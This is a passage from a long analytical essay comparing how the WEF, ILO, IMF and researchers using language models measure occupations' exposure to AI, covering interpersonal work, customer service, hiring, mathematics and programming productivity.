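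This sorting depends heavily on the skills component. Across occupations, complementarity (θ) and exposure have a weak positive correlation of 0.17. Without the skills component, the correlation is −0.21, so more exposed occupations would tend to have less complementarity. Pizzinelli and colleagues reason that long training leaves room to teach people to work with AI. That's plausible for future doctors or lawyers, but long training is also expensive, which gives employers a reason to look for a substitute.

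The results also depend on using medians as cutoffs. Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that their measures only compare occupations with one another and can't show how many workers are exposed in absolute terms. The IMF slides nevertheless put about 40% of workers worldwide in "high-exposure occupations", which are those with exposure above the median occupation's.

The adjustment also narrows the gap between advanced and emerging economies because it makes a larger reduction for professional jobs, which are more common in advanced economies. Similarly, *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026), an ILO working paper, finds that developing economies have less exposure to automation but comparable potential for augmentation.

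### The same jobs under different rules

Most of the disagreements arise because the methods treat the same feature of a job in different ways.

| Feature of the job | World Economic Forum | ILO | IMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody must answer for the result | Lowers the potential for automation and augmentation | No separate question | Raises complementarity |
| Live exchange in person | Lowers the potential for both | No separate question | Raises complementarity |
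| Live exchange by telephone | Lowers the potential for both | No separate question | Doesn't count |
| Long training | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Raises complementarity |
| Sign of augmentation | One or two yeses out of six answers | Low mean, wide spread | High exposure, high complementarity |

For paralegals, the answer depends on how a method treats responsibility. The Forum probably gives them a low rating because their work is complex and carries legal risk. In the IMF's index these features count towards augmentation, which is why lawyers are in the group most likely to gain from AI. Paralegals use many of the same abilities as lawyers, so their exposure should also be high, but they need less training and have less freedom to decide, so their θ should be lower than a lawyer's. If it is below the median, they belong with clerks in the group most at risk. Under the ILO's rules,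 their class would depend on how highly raters score drafting and document review, and on how much those scores differ from the scores for interviewing people. Mouchel and colleagues, who consider only whether a model would save time, give paralegals 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For customer service representatives, the methods disagree mainly about whether talking to customers by telephone protects the job from automation. Under the Forum's written rule, a conversation with a customer is a live exchange and can't count as automatable. The IMF's communication component covers only face-to-face discussions and public speaking. O\*NET also records how often people use the telephone and deal with customers, but Pizzinelli and colleagues left both measures out. They give telephone customer service as an example of work that follows set routines and that software could take over. Gmyrek and colleagues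 also mention customer service, along with clerical and financial jobs, as exposed work.

Interior designers would probably count as augmentable under all three methods, though for different reasons. Under the Forum's rule, choosing a layout alone meets one criterion because it is non-routine, while discussing it with a client meets a second, which lowers the potential. The usual mix of drawings, cost estimates and site visits should get uneven scores under the ILO's rule, which would put the occupation in Gradient 1 or 2. The closest published example in the IMF's index is fashion designers, whose work is the least automated and least structured of any occupation.

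The agreement may not last. If models get better at producing drawings and estimates, raters will score those tasks higher, and interior designers will move up the ILO's gradients. Their θ won't change, because it doesn't measure what a model can do.

### Workers, experts and earlier scores

Scores for the 2025 ILO index came from several kinds of raters, so they show how much raters disagree. The first step used three language models and the 29,753 tasks in Poland's national classification. All three models scored clerical work highest, but they differed on other work. One of them, Gemini Flash 1.5, put most tasks either below 0.25 or above 0.6.

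Gmyrek and colleagues surveyed 1,640 people employed in Poland. Each respondent used a slider to rate 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group, and together they covered 2,861 tasks. Half had never used generative AI, and people who used it often tended to give higher scores. For 91.5% of the tasks, respondents didn't report doing anything similar at work. The survey was meant to draw on workers' knowledge of their jobs, but many respondents had never used the technology and knew little about the tasks they were rating.

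Labour market specialists then reviewed 608 of the tasks. The ILO chose people who know how work gets done over technologists, who it thought would overstate what the technology can do. Some of the differences were large:

| Task | Workers | Specialists | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding with various machines | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Estimating a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Keeping records of children's classes | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

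GPT-4o and Gemini each saw both scores and proposed a compromise, and the researchers averaged the two proposals. The proposals had a 0.96 correlation, which Gmyrek and colleagues take as a sign that models converge once they have enough background knowledge. Some of that agreement must come from both models having seen the same two scores. A language model then used the adjusted scores as examples to rate the 3,265 tasks in the international classification, and the researchers checked the largest changes from 2023 by hand.

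The mean score across occupations hardly changed, from 0.30 in 2023 to 0.29 in 2025, but scores for individual occupations moved in both directions. Scores for clerical occupations fell. In 2023 GPT-4 had given scores as high as 0.9 to some tasks, such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, but two years of use had shown that people still do much of this work. Scores rose for web developers, database specialists and some financial occupations as models became able to handle images, audio and multi-step work.

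The share of the world's workers in occupations that the ILO counts as affected fell from 31.5% to 23.8%. The ILO changed the raters and the classes at the same time, so the fall doesn't show that AI became less relevant to work.

### Evidence or a model's prior beliefs

Language models now do much of the rating of jobs' exposure to AI. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (May 2026) argue that a model given no evidence can only rely on its prior, which is what it learned about AI's abilities in training. They apply this criticism to the 2023 scores by Eloundou and colleagues and to the ILO's scores. They want exposure scores to be reproducible, based on outside evidence, supported by reasoning people can inspect, and updated regularly as AI changes.

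Models' ratings are fragile when they aren't supported by evidence. Raising only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels. When the models were given news articles and research abstracts about AI, along with O\*NET's facts about working conditions, the same change altered fewer than 1.6% of labels. Where the labels with and without evidence differed, both automatic judges and human annotators preferred the label with evidence in over 72% of cases.

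Consistent labels can still be wrong, because a model that reads the same articles each time can repeat the same mistake. Press coverage of AI is also often promotional. The automatic judges saw the written reasons behind each label, and a reason that cites sources is likely to look better whether or not the label is right.

In November 2026 Mouchel and colleagues published an open index that tests their argument more strictly. Seven models that are free to download rated 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. To meet the threshold, the assistant must still halve the time a task takes at equal quality, but it is now assumed to be a 2026 agent that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's account, without any special connection to the employer's systems.

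Every model rated the tasks with and without added context. The context included retrieved articles and abstracts, six facts about working conditions, and instructions to split the task into two to five parts and base the label on the part that takes the most time. The researchers combined the seven ratings, weighting them either equally or to fit records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for.

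| Version | Mean task score | US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 scores | 0.348 | 36.2 million (27.7%) |
| 2026, no context, equal weights | 0.465 | 69.0 million (52.8%) |
| 2026, no context, fitted to usage | 0.377 | 49.9 million (38.2%) |
| 2026, context, equal weights | 0.311 | 39.0 million (29.9%) |
| 2026, context, fitted to usage | 0.257 | 30.1 million (23.0%) |

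Adding context takes 30 million workers out of the exposed group under equal weights. This doesn't fully support the case made in May. Context brought occupations' scores closer to recorded usage, but the models mostly ranked tasks just as well or better without it. The researchers also declined to count head-to-head comparisons of labels as evidence, because those they had run during development used curated sets of tasks. Since the articles always came with the instructions, the instructions may have caused most of the effect.

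The order of occupations is steadier than the level. The rank correlation between the 2023 scores and the index with context and fitted weights is 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. Individual occupations can still move a long way:

| Occupation | 2023 scores | 2026, context, fitted to usage |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
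| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |

Exposure scores fall most for physical and real-time work and rise most for analysis and work with documents. The fall for court reporters is surprising, since software transcribes speech well, but the imagined assistant has no sensors of its own, and taking down a live hearing probably counts as the slowest part of the job. The new scores also widen the gap in exposure between low-paid and high-paid workers. Mean exposure falls by about half for the lowest-paid fifth of workers, from 0.177 to 0.086, but only from 0.498 to 0.418 for the highest-paid fifth.

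None of these changes can be attributed to better AI alone, because the rubric, the models and the prompt all changed together. The most important choice, which predates these changes, is how much credit to give tasks that a model could speed up only with extra software or the ability to handle images. In the 2023 scores, 41.4% of tasks are in this class, while the seven models, when given context, put between 12% and 24% there. The next table shows how many million US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5 when such tasks get no credit, half credit (the usual choice) or full credit.

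| Credit | 2023 scores | 2026, context, equal weights | 2026, context, fitted to usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With no credit for software that may not exist yet, both 2026 versions count more exposed workers than the 2023 scores do, and with full credit both count far fewer. The ranking of occupations also becomes less stable with no credit, as the rank correlation between the 2023 scores and the fitted index drops to 0.54. Most of the rankings' apparent stability therefore depends on giving that software some credit.

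### Counting the time saved at each step

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (July 2026), Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make the rating itself more concrete by having a language model play a worker who uses a chatbot. The simulated worker splits a task into steps, then estimates how long each step normally takes and how much time the chatbot would save on it. The savings are added up to give a total for the task. The researchers run this three times and keep the median.

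For comparison, they had a model rate the same tasks with a conventional rubric that others had updated from the 2023 one. They count a task as at least moderately exposed if AI would save at least 25% of the time it takes, rather than the usual 50%. In the simulation, 46.6% of occupations have at least half of their tasks above that threshold, compared with 68.7% under the rubric.

One example is a restaurant host who takes and records reservations. The rubric gives a saving of 80–100%, assuming a system handles nearly everything under human supervision. The simulation gives 0–25% because the work includes updating the waiting list and calling guests back, and a chatbot with no link to the booking system is little help with either.

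Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to rubrics that credit models with abilities they don't fully have. The restaurant example suggests that missing connections between systems matter at least as much, the same issue that separates the 2023 scores from the November index. Their own analysis of the simulations supports this, because although physical work is the most common obstacle to saving time, privacy rules and employers' proprietary systems also hold back many tasks. Employers can remove some of these obstacles without a better model. An agent that works in office software through the host's account might already get past some of them, but the simulation covers only chatbots.

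The simulation's step-by-step record lets readers see where an estimate comes from and dispute it. A restaurant manager, for example, could look at the time listed for calling guests back and say that it takes half as long. But the minutes and the savings are both a model's guesses, not measurements of a real host at work.

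## Interpersonal skills

Under most scoring methods, contact with another person, such as the restaurant host's call to a guest, is a reason to expect less automation. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, a task that involves live exchange can't count as automatable, and the IMF's index counts face-to-face discussion towards complementarity. The reason such contact should protect a job is less clear. The model might handle the call badly, or the guest might want to talk to a person however well the model does. A law, or the need to hold somebody responsible, might also require a person, which matters a great deal for a prescription but hardly at all for a table booking.

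These reasons lead to different predictions.

| Reason | What keeps a person in the job | What should happen as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Models do the task worse than people | The protection shrinks |
| Preference | Customers, patients or colleagues want a person | The protection lasts while people can tell the difference and mind it |
| Accountability | Law or an organisation's rules require a person | The protection lasts until somebody changes the rule |

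Accountability does more to keep a role in human hands than to preserve the number of jobs in it. For example, an August 2025 Illinois law bars AI from providing therapy but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative work. Therapists who spend less time on notes can see more patients, so the state might need fewer therapists for the same number of sessions.

### Why social skills pay

Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) provides the best-known evidence that social skills became more valuable as computers spread. Growth in high-paying jobs had slowed after 2000, which was puzzling if computers favour skilled workers. Deming suggested that computers had begun to replace some analytical work but were still poor at simulating human interaction.

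The paper's model treats teamwork as trade. Two workers have the same list of tasks, and each is relatively better at some of them. They produce more if they specialise and swap the results, but they lose part of what they swap because they have to explain things to each other and adjust. Each worker has a social skill between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two skills gives S\*, the fraction of traded work that is left after this loss. If both workers have a skill of 0.9, S\* is 0.81, and they lose 19% of what they trade.

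Another number, θ, describes how much the workers' relative strengths vary from task to task. If θ is zero, one worker is better at everything by the same ratio and they gain nothing by trading. Deming interprets a high θ as unpredictable work with no single best method. The share of tasks that the workers keep to themselves is then

share not traded = −ln(S\*) ÷ θ,

and if the result is 1 or more, they don't trade at all. Some invented values show how it behaves:

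| Social skill of each worker | Not traded if θ = 1 | Not traded if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 51% |

Workers with poor social skills do too many tasks themselves, including ones they are bad at, instead of trading them with coworkers. The model predicts that social skills raise wages most in nonroutine jobs, where workers gain more from each trade, and that they raise wages more for workers with high cognitive skill, who have more to offer in a trade.

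In this model, talking to people is overhead rather than a task, and a worker who needs more meetings to produce the same output has lower social skill. The model is therefore better at explaining why colleagues benefit from getting on with each other than at explaining jobs that consist of conversation.

To test these ideas, Deming rated the social skills each occupation requires, using four O\*NET items (coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness), and divided occupations at the median for social skills and for mathematics. Between 1980 and 2012, the share of the US labour force in jobs high in both grew by 7.2 percentage points. The share in jobs high in social skills but low in mathematics grew by 4.6 points, and the share in jobs high in mathematics but low in social skills fell by 3.3. Wages in this last group rose by only 5.9%, compared with about 26% in jobs high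 in both, which suggests that a shortage of mathematically trained people did not cause the decline.

Deming also compared two generations of Americans at ages 25 to 33. The table shows the differences associated with a skill level one standard deviation higher.

| | Late 1980s and early 1990s | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Social skills: chance of full-time work | +0.7 points | +3.0 points |
| Social skills: hourly wage | +2.0% | +3.7% |
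| Cognitive skills: hourly wage | +20.3% | +15.1% |

Social skills became more valuable, though cognitive skills still paid about four times as much. This comparison measured social skills crudely, with two survey questions about how outgoing people were, so the true return to social skills could be higher.

These results describe the past well, but the forecast people often draw from them is weaker. Deming argued that work requiring social interaction resists automation because it relies on tacit knowledge, the unstated rules people follow in reading each other. Autor and colleagues made the same argument about nonroutine tasks, and both arguments are less convincing now that models can learn from examples without being given explicit rules.

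In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that STEM jobs were growing fast again, while growth in low-paid service jobs, such as home health aides and barbers, had stalled since 2010. Retail sales jobs fell by 850,000, or 25%, between 2013 and 2023, even though the economy as a whole added more than 19 million jobs.

The retail figure counts against the idea that working with other people protects jobs. Arntz and colleagues had lowered their estimate of the automation risk for retail salespeople because nearly all of them work with others. But online shops let customers buy things without talking to anyone, so they didn't need a machine that could talk like a sales assistant. A rater who judges only whether a model could hold the conversation will miss cases like this, where a business removes the need for one.

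Language models could raise or lower the return to social skills. The Minneapolis Fed's *How much of your job will AI take over* describes a model by the economists Freund and Mann in which the workers who gain most are good at customer service and coordination but weak at processing information. Once software processes the information, they can move into jobs that had been closed to them. But in Deming's framework, a worker could hand a task to a language model instead of a colleague, and then would have nobody to coordinate with. Wage data may not soon show which effect is larger, because in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI for their jobs, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, a survey study by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) that Deming co-wrote.

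### When a model does the talking

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so agents who had it could be compared with those who did not yet have it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

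Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that customers' sentiment improved and agents were less likely to leave. This is augmentation, since a person still runs the conversation. But the weakest agents gained the most, which is hard to explain if the software can't reproduce the skill of dealing with customers. The assistant seems to have passed on some of what good agents already knew.

An AI voice agent can conduct an entire job interview. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel tested this with real applicants for customer service jobs. According to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), 67,056 of the 70,884 applications were eligible, and the researchers randomly assigned these to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

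Among the 53,660 applicants who could not choose their interviewer, those interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely, in relative terms, to get an offer. They were also more likely to start the job and to stay through the short follow-up period. If AI interviews had produced more offers simply by making weak candidates look good, one would expect more of the new hires to leave early.

The AI interviews also had drawbacks. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical glitches disrupted about 7% of them, applicants found the voice much less natural, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes.

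The Forum put interviewing people in its low-potential class. The experiment suggests that interviewing involves two tasks, and that a model can draw out the information, at least for a customer service job, while a person judges it. The experiment did not test whether the model could also make the hiring decision.

*Better Together* (2025) reports similar experiments with applicants for software jobs, who had an AI interview before a human one. In the first version of the study, AI screening raised the share of candidates who passed the final human interview by about 20 percentage points. Part of the explanation is that the AI checked the skills applicants listed on their résumés. In one experiment, it rated about 21% of those who completed the interview "Not Familiar" with a required technical skill they had listed. Finding these discrepancies takes patience and some knowledge of programming,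 but not much rapport. The study has no data on how well the people hired did their jobs.

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum* (2023), by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, tested ChatGPT on 195 questions that doctors had already answered online. Health professionals compared the replies without knowing who had written which. They preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of evaluations, and rated 45.1% of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

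The comparison shows that a model from 2022 could already write text that professionals recognise as empathetic, and models have improved a great deal since. It doesn't show that a chatbot comforts people better than their own doctor would, because the doctors were volunteers writing on a public forum, often briefly, and the judges were not the patients. For written exchanges and short structured calls, models' lack of capability is no longer a good reason to expect people to keep doing the work.

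### Whether people mind a machine

People may still care whether a message comes from a person or an AI, and better writing alone won't change that. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that recipients felt more heard by messages AI had written than by messages from people, but felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI.

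In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, the chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers were told at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

By contrast, nearly four in five job applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, eWeek reports, possibly because it was more convenient to schedule. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reviews earlier studies of highly automated interviews, which found differences in how fair applicants thought the process was, how much control they felt they had, and whether they accepted it. One proposed explanation is a lack of two-way communication. A voice agent that responds to applicants might partly fix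 that, though nobody has shown that this is why applicants chose it.

The applicants wanted to get through a step in the hiring process, and the AI made that easier. The people who got sales calls hadn't asked for them, and learning that the caller was a machine gave them an easy reason to hang up. Someone who writes about a bad day wants another person's attention, which a machine can't fully supply. A preference for people may therefore depend less on the occupation than on what the other person wants from the exchange. If so, the preference should last longest where attention is most of the service, as in counselling, and fade fastest where people mainly want an answer.

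Preference and accountability are hard to separate in data on how companies use AI. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) maps AI applications onto a detailed classification of work activities and finds none for several activities that involve interaction or authority, including giving orders, authorising and assigning. It attributes this to a mixture of human preferences, concerns about accountability and organisational norms. The absence of products is weak evidence for that explanation, since it could also mean that nobody has found a market for them. For authorising, at least, capability is unlikely to be the obstacle, because simple software can approve a request. The difficulty is deciding who is accountable for a mistaken approval.

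### Human strengths and employment

Loaiza and Rigobon (2025), in *The Limits of AI in Financial Services*, look for capabilities that AI will never be able to replace. They propose five groups, abbreviated as EPOCH: empathy, presence, opinion (including judgement and ethics), creativity, and hope (including vision and leadership).

MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings* describes how researchers turned the list of five EPOCH capabilities into an index. They sorted nearly 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 750 clusters of similar tasks and scored each cluster on its risk of automation, potential for augmentation and use of EPOCH capabilities. They compared these scores with changes in US employment from 2016 to 2024. Employment tended to fall where automation scores were high. It also tended to fall where augmentation scores were high, which the researchers attribute to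 firms producing more without hiring. Employment tended to grow with all five human capabilities, most strongly with hope, followed by opinion.

This fits the idea that human strengths protect jobs, but it isn't strong evidence about language models. Most of the period was before ChatGPT's release, so the growth is probably due more to older trends, such as the long rise in management jobs. Also, empathy and presence, the two most clearly interpersonal groups, don't have the largest effects.

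The index also mixes the three reasons for keeping a person. *The EPOCH of AI* (Rigobon, 2026) lists non-verbal cues, trust and accountability among the capabilities. Reading non-verbal cues is a skill that a model might acquire. Trust depends partly on the customer, and accountability on rules about who takes the blame. A single score can't show which of these reasons will weaken as models improve.

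The scoring is also open to dispute. In an example from *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work? (2026)*, people and a language model rated whether a survey researcher needs EPOCH capabilities to review, classify and record data. The people's score of 3.20 indicated agreement, while the model's score of 0.40 indicated strong disagreement. The model's rating treated the task as a technical procedure, which fits the task description. The people may have been thinking of the wider job.

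In *AI Exposure and the Future of Work*, Vasilauskas and Horrigan (2026) of the Upjohn Institute, an American employment research organisation, compared equally exposed occupations to see which ones do better. They rated 2,087 work activities from O\*NET and found in-person interaction and caregiving much less exposed than documentation, scheduling or data analysis. *AI Unboxed and Jobs* (2024), using records from Denmark, Portugal and Sweden, similarly finds the highest exposure in white-collar work with little social interaction.

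The Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026) gives the projected change in employment from 2024 to 2034 for the most exposed quarter of occupations:

| Education that the occupation typically requires | Projected change |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +7.2% |
| Some college or an associate's degree | −4.2% |
| High school diploma or less | −3.6% |

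So exposure alone is a weak predictor of whether an occupation will grow. But these are government projections rather than outcomes, and they group occupations by education, not social skill. Graduate jobs may do better because they involve more persuasion and judgement, but licensing requirements or demand for what the occupations produce could explain the gap just as well. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) summarises an earlier version of the study, which lists accountants and information security analysts among the growing jobs and customer service representatives among the shrinking ones. If contact with customers mattered most, one would expect the reverse.

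### Scripts, trust and negotiation

Customer service also stands out in employment records. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025; updated November 2026) found that the number of workers under 30 fell in occupations whose exposure to AI rose most. Most of the decline came from office and administrative support, particularly customer service. The number of young workers in healthcare and service jobs held up. This difference suggests that "work with people" is too broad a category, though Dominski and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the difference.

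Jobs that involve talking to people differ in how much of the conversation the employer can write in advance. A telemarketer makes an offer, hears one of a few common objections and gives a prepared answer. This makes the Forum's high automation score for telemarketers more plausible. In the 2019 experiment, chatbots already matched proficient sellers on highly structured calls. Telemarketers are now protected partly because customers hang up on machines and partly because the law restricts automated calls. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls, so callers who use them generally need consent from the people they call.

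Deming drew a similar distinction in 2017. He expected social skills to matter in customer service to the extent that the final product is uncertain and the worker shapes it to the client's needs. The invented letting-agency assistant does both kinds of work. The assistant can follow a script when phoning tenants to remind them of an inspection, but not when agreeing a repayment plan with a tenant who is behind on rent, because that tenant has to explain what went wrong and trust the agency to keep its side of the deal. A model might find better words than the assistant, but it couldn't promise anything unless the agency had decided to be bound by its output.

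The agency could make that decision, for example by letting the model offer any delay of up to three months and pass harder cases to a person. Most of the negotiation would then follow a script. Shops made a similar change long before computers, when they replaced haggling with price tags.

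## STEM skills and complex problem solving

In 2023 the World Economic Forum also predicted that language models would help engineers, scientists and mathematicians rather than replace them, because their jobs need critical thinking and complex problem solving. Since then, models have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but they still do badly at some much less famous research tasks.

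### What the 2023 exposure scores showed

Eloundou and colleagues regressed their exposure scores on O\*NET's ratings of how important each of eleven skills is in an occupation, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each coefficient is the difference in exposure between an occupation where a skill matters most and one where it matters least, if the other ten skills are equally important in both. As before, α gives no credit to tasks that need extra software, β gives half credit and ζ gives full credit.

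| Skill | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.64 | +0.62 | +0.61 |
| Writing | +0.37 | +0.47 | +0.57 |
| Mathematics | −0.13 | +0.16 | +0.45 |
| Science | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Critical thinking | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.13 |

The published table lists the ζ coefficient for mathematics as 0.79, which must be a misprint. An occupation's β is the average of its α and ζ, so each β coefficient should also be the average of the α and ζ coefficients. The first few ζ entries satisfy this only if they move down a row, which makes the ζ coefficient for mathematics 0.45.

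The association with mathematics changes sign, perhaps because the raters thought the chatbots of early 2023 were bad at mathematics but could easily imagine software that would make up for that weakness.

The results for science and critical thinking don't fit well with the Forum's prediction that models will be most helpful in work that needs critical thinking. If that were right, such work should have high exposure, because exposure includes augmentation. Eloundou and colleagues found that it had low exposure, which means their raters expected models to do little to automate or augment it. The Forum could reach a different answer because it didn't assess how much time a model would save.

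Scientists can have high exposure despite the negative coefficient on science skills. If science and programming are both 0.7 more important in one of two otherwise identical jobs, science lowers that job's β by 0.16 and programming raises it by 0.44, a net increase of 0.28. The human raters judged two thirds of animal scientists' tasks to be exposed under α, and all of mathematicians' tasks under ζ. The negative coefficient may partly reflect hands-on jobs such as veterinary work, where science skills matter but the rubric counts physical tasks as unexposed.

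### Unlike tasks under one label

"STEM" covers at least five kinds of work that have little in common: writing code, proving theorems, running laboratory experiments, designing things and choosing which problems to work on. Even one job can mix most of them. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a kind of O\*NET for AI research, which divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. A single score for "AI researcher" would hide this detail.

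In *Math 2.0*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives three reasons why proofs suit machine learning. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a computer can check a proof written in the right format. Finding a proof requires no equipment or real-world data. AI can also learn from an enormous digital literature. Tao says AI performs much worse on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data.

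The same considerations separate the other kinds of STEM work.

| Work | How people find out whether the result is good | Does it need the physical world? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | They check each step, by hand or by computer | No |
| Code | Tests catch many errors within minutes, but may miss that the program solves the wrong problem | Rarely |
| Design | They calculate and simulate, then build a prototype | Usually |
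| Laboratory work | They repeat the experiment, which can take months | Yes |
| Choosing problems | They see what came of it, often years later | No |

If Tao is right, how hard a task is for people matters less than how quickly someone can tell a good answer from a bad one. A proof can take decades to find but only an afternoon to check. The Forum's question about whether a task is non-routine doesn't capture this difference, because the answer would be yes for all five tasks.

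### Mathematics

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Andreas Maier describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. According to the proof, multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no method can do better. Doubling n would therefore multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method students learn. Decades of human effort had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to eventually reach 2.

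Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes this kind of result as one of hundreds. In another, OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and it is one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each.

According to Tao, the person prompting the model increasingly often needs no special expertise to get such a solution. In these cases, the model automates the task. Tao also points out that most frontier problems remain unsolved, even with massive computing power. But that leaves work for mathematicians only if they can solve some of the problems that models can't.

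The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Ord's distinction is real, but it protects fewer jobs than it might seem to, because very few mathematicians have ever opened up a new field. Most teach, apply known methods or prove results that follow from other people's questions.

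The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences has a longer list of what people will still need to do. As quoted by Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, it includes identifying promising questions, providing key ideas, assessing whether AI-generated results are reliable and turning discoveries into something useful. It already looks doubtful that people will still need to provide the key ideas. The computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, writes that the systems he has worked with are producing beautiful new ideas, well beyond arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. Computers can also check many proofs, though someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

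### Programming

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), people there also increasingly use it to write tests and check the code. Import AI also tracks the evaluation organisation METR's estimates of how long the tasks that models can complete about half the time would take a skilled person. This length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours by the spring of 2026. A 50% success rate is too low for unsupervised work but often good enough when tests can catch the failures.

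The early controlled studies measured only how much faster a programmer works with an assistant. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), 95 freelance programmers wrote a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type, took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161. The task was short and started from scratch, which is where such a tool should do best.

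In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, though the estimate was imprecise. Less experienced developers gained more.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 METR study by Becker, Rush and colleagues, found the opposite. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards still believed they had been about 20% faster. This makes it hard to trust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

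METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thinks these estimates probably understate the time saved, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which left the tasks where AI mattered least.

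Trials like this may also be poorly suited to measuring the agents of late 2026, because they compare how long a developer takes with and without help, on the assumption that the developer does the task. When an agent does a day's work while the developer does something else, "time taken" can mean the agent's hours or the few minutes the developer spends on instructions and review. The trials are evidence about augmentation and don't show how much of the job has since been automated.

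More recent evidence comes from companies, though it isn't experimental. Patel notes that Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI. Other employers of programmers are probably well behind, since an AI company has unusually good access to models and unusually keen users.

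Scientific programming shows a similar pattern. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 tasks in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program. Because the agents started with a working program and a clear goal, these tasks are among the easier parts of scientists' work to check.

### Choosing experiments

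*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well language models decide what to try next, a skill that experimental science requires. It used eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carries it out and reports back. The model then chooses the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and every run used the same coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

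They express the comparison as a ratio:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed for a result ÷ chip hours the model needed for the same result.

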